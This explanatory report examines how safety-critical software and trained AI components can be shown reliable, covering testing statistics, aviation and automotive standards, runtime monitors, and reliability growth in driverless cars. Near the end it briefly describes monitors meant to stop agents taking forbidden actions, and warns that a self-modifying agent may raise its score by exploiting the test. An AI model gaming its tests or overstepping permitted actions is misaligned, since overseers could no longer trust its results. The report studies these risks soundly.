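To show that a system meets the usual aviation reliability target, testers would have to run 10,000 copies for 34 years without a failure. They can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Even if one failure occurred during testing, it would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

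Faster testing helps with systems that receive few inputs. If a computer could test an input every tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet Butler and Finelli's requirement. At that speed, a flight-control program, which receives at least ten inputs a second, would need over a million years.

Shutdown systems seldom have to act, so testing can show more about their reliability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 failure-free demands. Engineers ran a test of that size on the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, but the test cases were not a representative sample of real demands. Experts concluded that all the evidence together supported a failure probability of only one in 1,000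 demands. A review of the plant's wider safety case showed that this was enough.

Littlewood also cites earlier work with Lorenzo Strigini showing that, after $n$ hours without a failure, one can claim only an even chance that the system will run for another $n$ hours without one. This follows if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, because the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is then $n/(n+t)$.

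These calculations are the same whether programmers wrote the software's rules or an algorithm learned them from data. Testing can't confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours for a conventional flight-control program either.

### When past service counts

Years of service provide far more hours than any test, but the 3/n rule assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as past ones. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires the two distributions to be identical, not just similar. Some programs, for example, switch to a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never came up in the old application but occasionally does in the new one, the program will sometimes stop doing its job, no matter how many hours it ran without failure before.

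Hidden dependencies cause similar problems. The developer of one program assured assessors that it did not use satellite positioning, but the program soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a GPS jammer.

The requirement for identical inputs, if applied literally, would rule out almost every service record. Engineers usually accept small differences, which weakens the evidence by an amount that nobody can calculate. This matters more for trained components, which can fail much more often after an ordinary change, such as earlier dusk in winter.

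The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. This is easy for a pressure shutdown, but testing an image classifier requires a correct label for each image, and people sometimes mislabel images. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the test can't reliably confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

### How regulators approve conventional software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, assigns each program a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, from A ("catastrophic") through C ("major") to E (no effect on safety). Programs at higher levels must meet more objectives and undergo more independent checking. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

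Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to requirements, which helps expose functions that nobody asked for. Reviewers read the requirements, design and code. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

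For example, take the rule "close the valve if the pressure is above 12 bar and the sensor is healthy". Three tests are enough for level A coverage. Both conditions are true in the first, only the pressure condition is false in the second, and only the sensor condition is false in the third. These tests would catch the mistake of writing "or" instead of "and". If they used pressures of 5 and 20 bar, they would miss a limit mistyped as 15, but a test at 12.1 bar, based on the requirement, would catch it.

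This evidence mostly concerns how the software was developed, not how reliable it is. According to DO-178B, the previous edition, the committee examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors but trusted none of them enough to set numerical requirements. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but has not been shown to be sufficient. There is little data on how reliable software from a given process turns out to be, and such data would describe only the average program. Ladkin and Littlewood find the same gap in IEC 61508, which sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target.

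Designers who don't know a program's failure rate can also end up improving the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part can cause a failure on its own. The mechanical part has a failure rate of one in 100, and the third part has a rate of one in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will try to improve the third part. But if the program's real rate is one in 100, the pair fails together at a rate of one in 10,000, ten times the third part's rate, and engineers should improve the pair first.

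The safety record of modern airliners suggests that certification usually works, as Littlewood accepts, though capable engineers also approved the software that failed on Ariane 5. There is therefore good evidence that certification has worked in the past, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how reliable a particular new program will be.

### Proof and simple designs

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody tested. Littlewood lists three limits: the proof may contain an error, the program may be too large to prove, and the specification may not describe what people need. Proof tools have become much more powerful since 2000, but they can't correct a bad specification. Even a correct proof that MCAS met its original specification would not have made the aircraft any safer.

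Testers can check some small programs on every possible input. Ashmore describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, possible inputs, so 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. Testers can't do this for a program that reads camera images. If each image consists of 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, there are $256^{150{,}000}$ possible inputs.

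Simple designs are useful even when the main system is complicated. Sizewell B's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is far simpler. Littlewood makes the pessimistic assumption that if the backup has any design flaw, it will fail exactly when the main system does. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a flaw, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{main system fails})\times P(\text{backup has a flaw})$$

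If the main system has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on demand and the backup has a one in 100 chance of containing a flaw, the combined chance of failure is one in a million. Direct testing could not realistically confirm that figure, but the two separate claims are modest enough to support.

Littlewood considers this assumption more plausible than independence between the failures of two complex programs. But it doesn't cover physical breakage, and it doesn't hold if engineers gave both systems the same wrong limit.

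### Which steps fail for a trained component

DO-178C still works for the conventional code around a trained component, including the code that runs the model, but it is hard to apply to the model's learned behaviour.

| Step | Conventional software | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers write them down | Training examples stand in for much of the specification |
| Traceability | Code leads back to a requirement | The learned numbers don't |
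| Review | Reviewers can read the rules | Reviewers can read the training program, but not the rules it produced |
| Structural coverage | Reveals code that no test exercised | A single image can execute nearly all the code |
| Proof | Works for many well-specified programs | Works for a few narrow properties, mostly of small models |

The National Academies point out that when examples serve as the specification for a machine-learning component, safety depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between those examples. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, also loses most of its meaning. A typical image model multiplies and adds the same learned numbers whatever the picture shows, so a photo of an empty road can run the same code as a photo of a pedestrian.

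Researchers can prove that some image models won't change their answer if the pixels change by less than a stated amount. These proofs don't show whether a model will recognize a person in an unusual coat, and the methods don't scale to large networks. The best accuracy the National Academies reported on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to deliberately altered images, was not much above 70%.

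The National Academies describe a scenario-based approach to replace the old steps. Developers divide the operating domain into situations, such as turning right across a crosswalk in the rain, and set data requirements for each. A separate team collects its own test data and measures the errors in each scenario. This prevents good results in common situations from hiding bad results in rare ones. Ordinary training encourages that imbalance because it minimises the average error.

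Setting a separate error limit for each scenario multiplies the amount of testing. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent test cases without an error. For 1,000 scenarios, that becomes 30 million cases, and more are needed if any errors occur. Developers can set looser limits where mistakes do little harm, but they still have to identify the scenarios. The National Academies conclude that current trained components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events.

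### Standards for machine learning

Aviation bodies have been writing a counterpart to DO-178C for trained components since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the joint committee drafting the standard, describes how the first edition limits the risk. That edition covers only supervised learning, in which a component learns from labelled examples. It excludes functions above level C and components that keep learning in service.

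The restriction to level C is sensible, but it depends on engineers rating the hazard correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS "major", the category that corresponds to level C, but such activations contributed to two crashes. The draft does not cover human factors or information security, which the committee is studying separately.

The committee was working through about 1,800 comments in August 2025 and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The web page for the group, EUROCAE's WG-114, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would require is due in mid-2027.

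The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) expects AI to meet existing safety levels, and it expects additional evidence where AI differs from conventional software. This evidence includes how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the model works in abnormal conditions, and how operators will detect a decline in performance. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

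The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. In June, EASA proposed guidance on reinforcement learning and on automation that can operate with little or no human intervention.

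ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the car industry standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Under it, developers should manage safety from the choice of data to monitoring on the road, and support their conclusions with a reasoned argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, similarly requires a safety case, in which evidence supports each claim. Applying these standards can reveal a missing argument, but it doesn't remove the statistical limits on the evidence.

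### Monitors that can overrule the trained part

The usual remedy is to put a small conventional program, called a runtime monitor, between the trained component and the machinery. The monitor checks each action the component proposes against a few fixed rules. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it or switches control to a simple backup. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and most thorough tests on the monitor.

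For a car approaching an obstacle, one rule could be to brake whenever the distance falls below

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the limit is about 24 metres. The formula is easy to check, and the monitor doesn't need to know whether the obstacle is a person or a bicycle.

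The monitor needs to know how far away an obstacle is. If it gets the distance from the same trained component that missed the obstacle, it will miss the mistake too. A separate lidar or radar can help, but it may also react to harmless objects such as plastic bags. Fear of such false alarms led Uber to program the one-second braking delay involved in the Tempe crash.

Other monitors are designed to detect when the system has left its operating domain or encountered something new. These often contain trained components too. A system approved only for motorways in good weather can use GPS to check that it is on a motorway, but it may need computer vision, which can fail, to recognise fog. Tesla's driving software failed to detect the effects of glare and dust on its cameras in some of the crashes that NHTSA investigated.

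Novelty is even harder to detect. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the distinctions that its training requires. If a component learned to tell cars from lorries by length alone, it would classify a horse-drawn carriage as long as a car as a car, and a novelty detector that used the same internal features would not flag it. Testers can try objects kept out of training, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter on the road.

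A monitor is also only as useful as its backup, and braking isn't always safe.

Monitors for agents have similar strengths and limits. Pan and colleagues recommend fixed rules that block clearly forbidden actions, and a second monitor that looks for sequences of individually ordinary steps that don't fit the task. A fixed rule can stop an agent from deleting a live database, but the second monitor is likely to make mistakes because it has to judge whether 40 permitted steps add up to something the user never wanted.

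### Is AI merely young?

Jets had far more accidents in their early decades than they do now, so AI-enabled software may only need time to become more reliable. Engineers use the term "reliability growth" for the improvement that comes from finding and repairing a system's faults.

In conventional software, growth slows down for a simple reason. Suppose a program starts with $N$ faults, and programmers repair each one perfectly when it first causes a failure. A fault that would cause failures at a rate $\lambda$ survives $t$ hours of use with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. This is never more than $1/(et)$, where $e$ is about 2.72, so the expected rate for the whole program is at most

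$$\frac{N}{et}$$

With 100 faults and a million hours of use, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 37 failures per million hours. Faults that cause frequent failures disappear early, while those that rarely cause failures are hard to find and remain. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. In another program, the average time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing to 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds, so nearly 12 times as much testing made it less than four times as reliable.

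Extrapolating reliability growth doesn't remove the limit on testing. Butler and Finelli fitted growth curves to six experimental programs and calculated how long testers would need to find just the last fault before the curves reached the required reliability. The times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Early driverless cars are a test of whether AI-enabled software improves in the same way. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month $t$ as $x_t e^{\alpha+\beta t}$, where $x_t$ is that month's mileage and a negative $\beta$ means that the rate per mile was falling. The 95% ranges below are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

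| Company | Disengagements | Change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 154 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Waymo | 224 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Zoox | 58 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. A fall of 7% a month would cut Cruise's rate by more than half in a year. The results for Waymo and Zoox are compatible with either no change or a worthwhile improvement. Waymo already had the lowest rate of the four, and diminishing returns could have slowed its progress. Its monthly counts also varied more than chance would explain, so Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error. Without that correction, Waymo would have seemed to be improving slightly.

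Disengagements are a poor proxy for safety, because a person usually decides when to take over. The rate can fall because the software has improved, the test drivers have come to trust it, or the company has chosen easier routes. It can rise when a company moves to harder streets or tells its drivers to be more cautious. Cruise's rate clearly improved, yet four years later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's rate showed no distinguishable improvement, yet the company went on to record far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Two companies are too few to prove the point, but nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the disengagement trends.

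AI systems' youth probably explains part of the gap between them and mature automated systems. Waymo has corrected faults that an older service might have found years ago, and newer language models make fewer mistakes on many tasks. But time alone did not give infusion pumps a record like aviation's. The growth formula also assumes a fixed set of faults and repairs that don't create new ones. When a robotaxi company expands into new cities, its software meets new situations in which it can fail, and retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations where it used to work.

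### Why updates weaken earlier evidence

A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends the conservative approach of treating the program as new after each repair and counting only the failure-free time since then. A good record of previous repairs is reassuring, but it can't establish an upper limit on the damage the latest one might do.

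The rule applies to conventional software too, but its developers can often reuse earlier evidence. If they change only the module that controls the cabin lights, and can show that it is separate from the flight controls, most of the evidence for the flight controls still holds. Retraining a model, however, can change most of its numbers at once. Training it to recognise flooded roads may slightly change how it recognises pedestrians, and no one can rule this out by reading the changes.

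Even a large fleet needs time to rebuild its safety evidence after a software change. Waymo's cars drove an average of about 12.6 million miles a month between early 2025 and mid-2026. If the company changed its driving software every month and engineers counted only the miles driven with the latest version, they would judge each version on about that distance. Average human drivers would have about 2.6 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. A version only as safe as those drivers would have about a 7% chance of having none, so even a month without such a crash wouldn't quite show, at 95% confidence, that the new version was safer.

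A new version of driving software usually behaves much like the previous one, so some of the evidence from earlier versions still applies after most updates. Developers can also replay recorded journeys, rerun old tests and release the update to a few cars first. These checks catch many mistakes, but how much of the earlier evidence to count remains a matter of judgment.

The aviation draft prohibits learning in service, which freezes the model and so keeps its past record relevant. But the National Academies argue that systems in open surroundings, such as city streets, have to keep collecting new cases and retraining because they keep encountering objects they have never seen. Such a system needs updates to stay safe, but each update makes its past record a little less relevant.

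Agents are easier to retest when the required reliability is lower. About 3,000 representative jobs without a failure would show a failure rate below one in 1,000, and a busy company could run that many in days, provided somebody can check the results. Agents that modify themselves would need retesting after every change they keep. Pan and colleagues recommend recording each change as a new version, testing it independently, and comparing failure rates before and after. They warn that a higher score after such a change may only mean that the agent has found a way to exploit the test.
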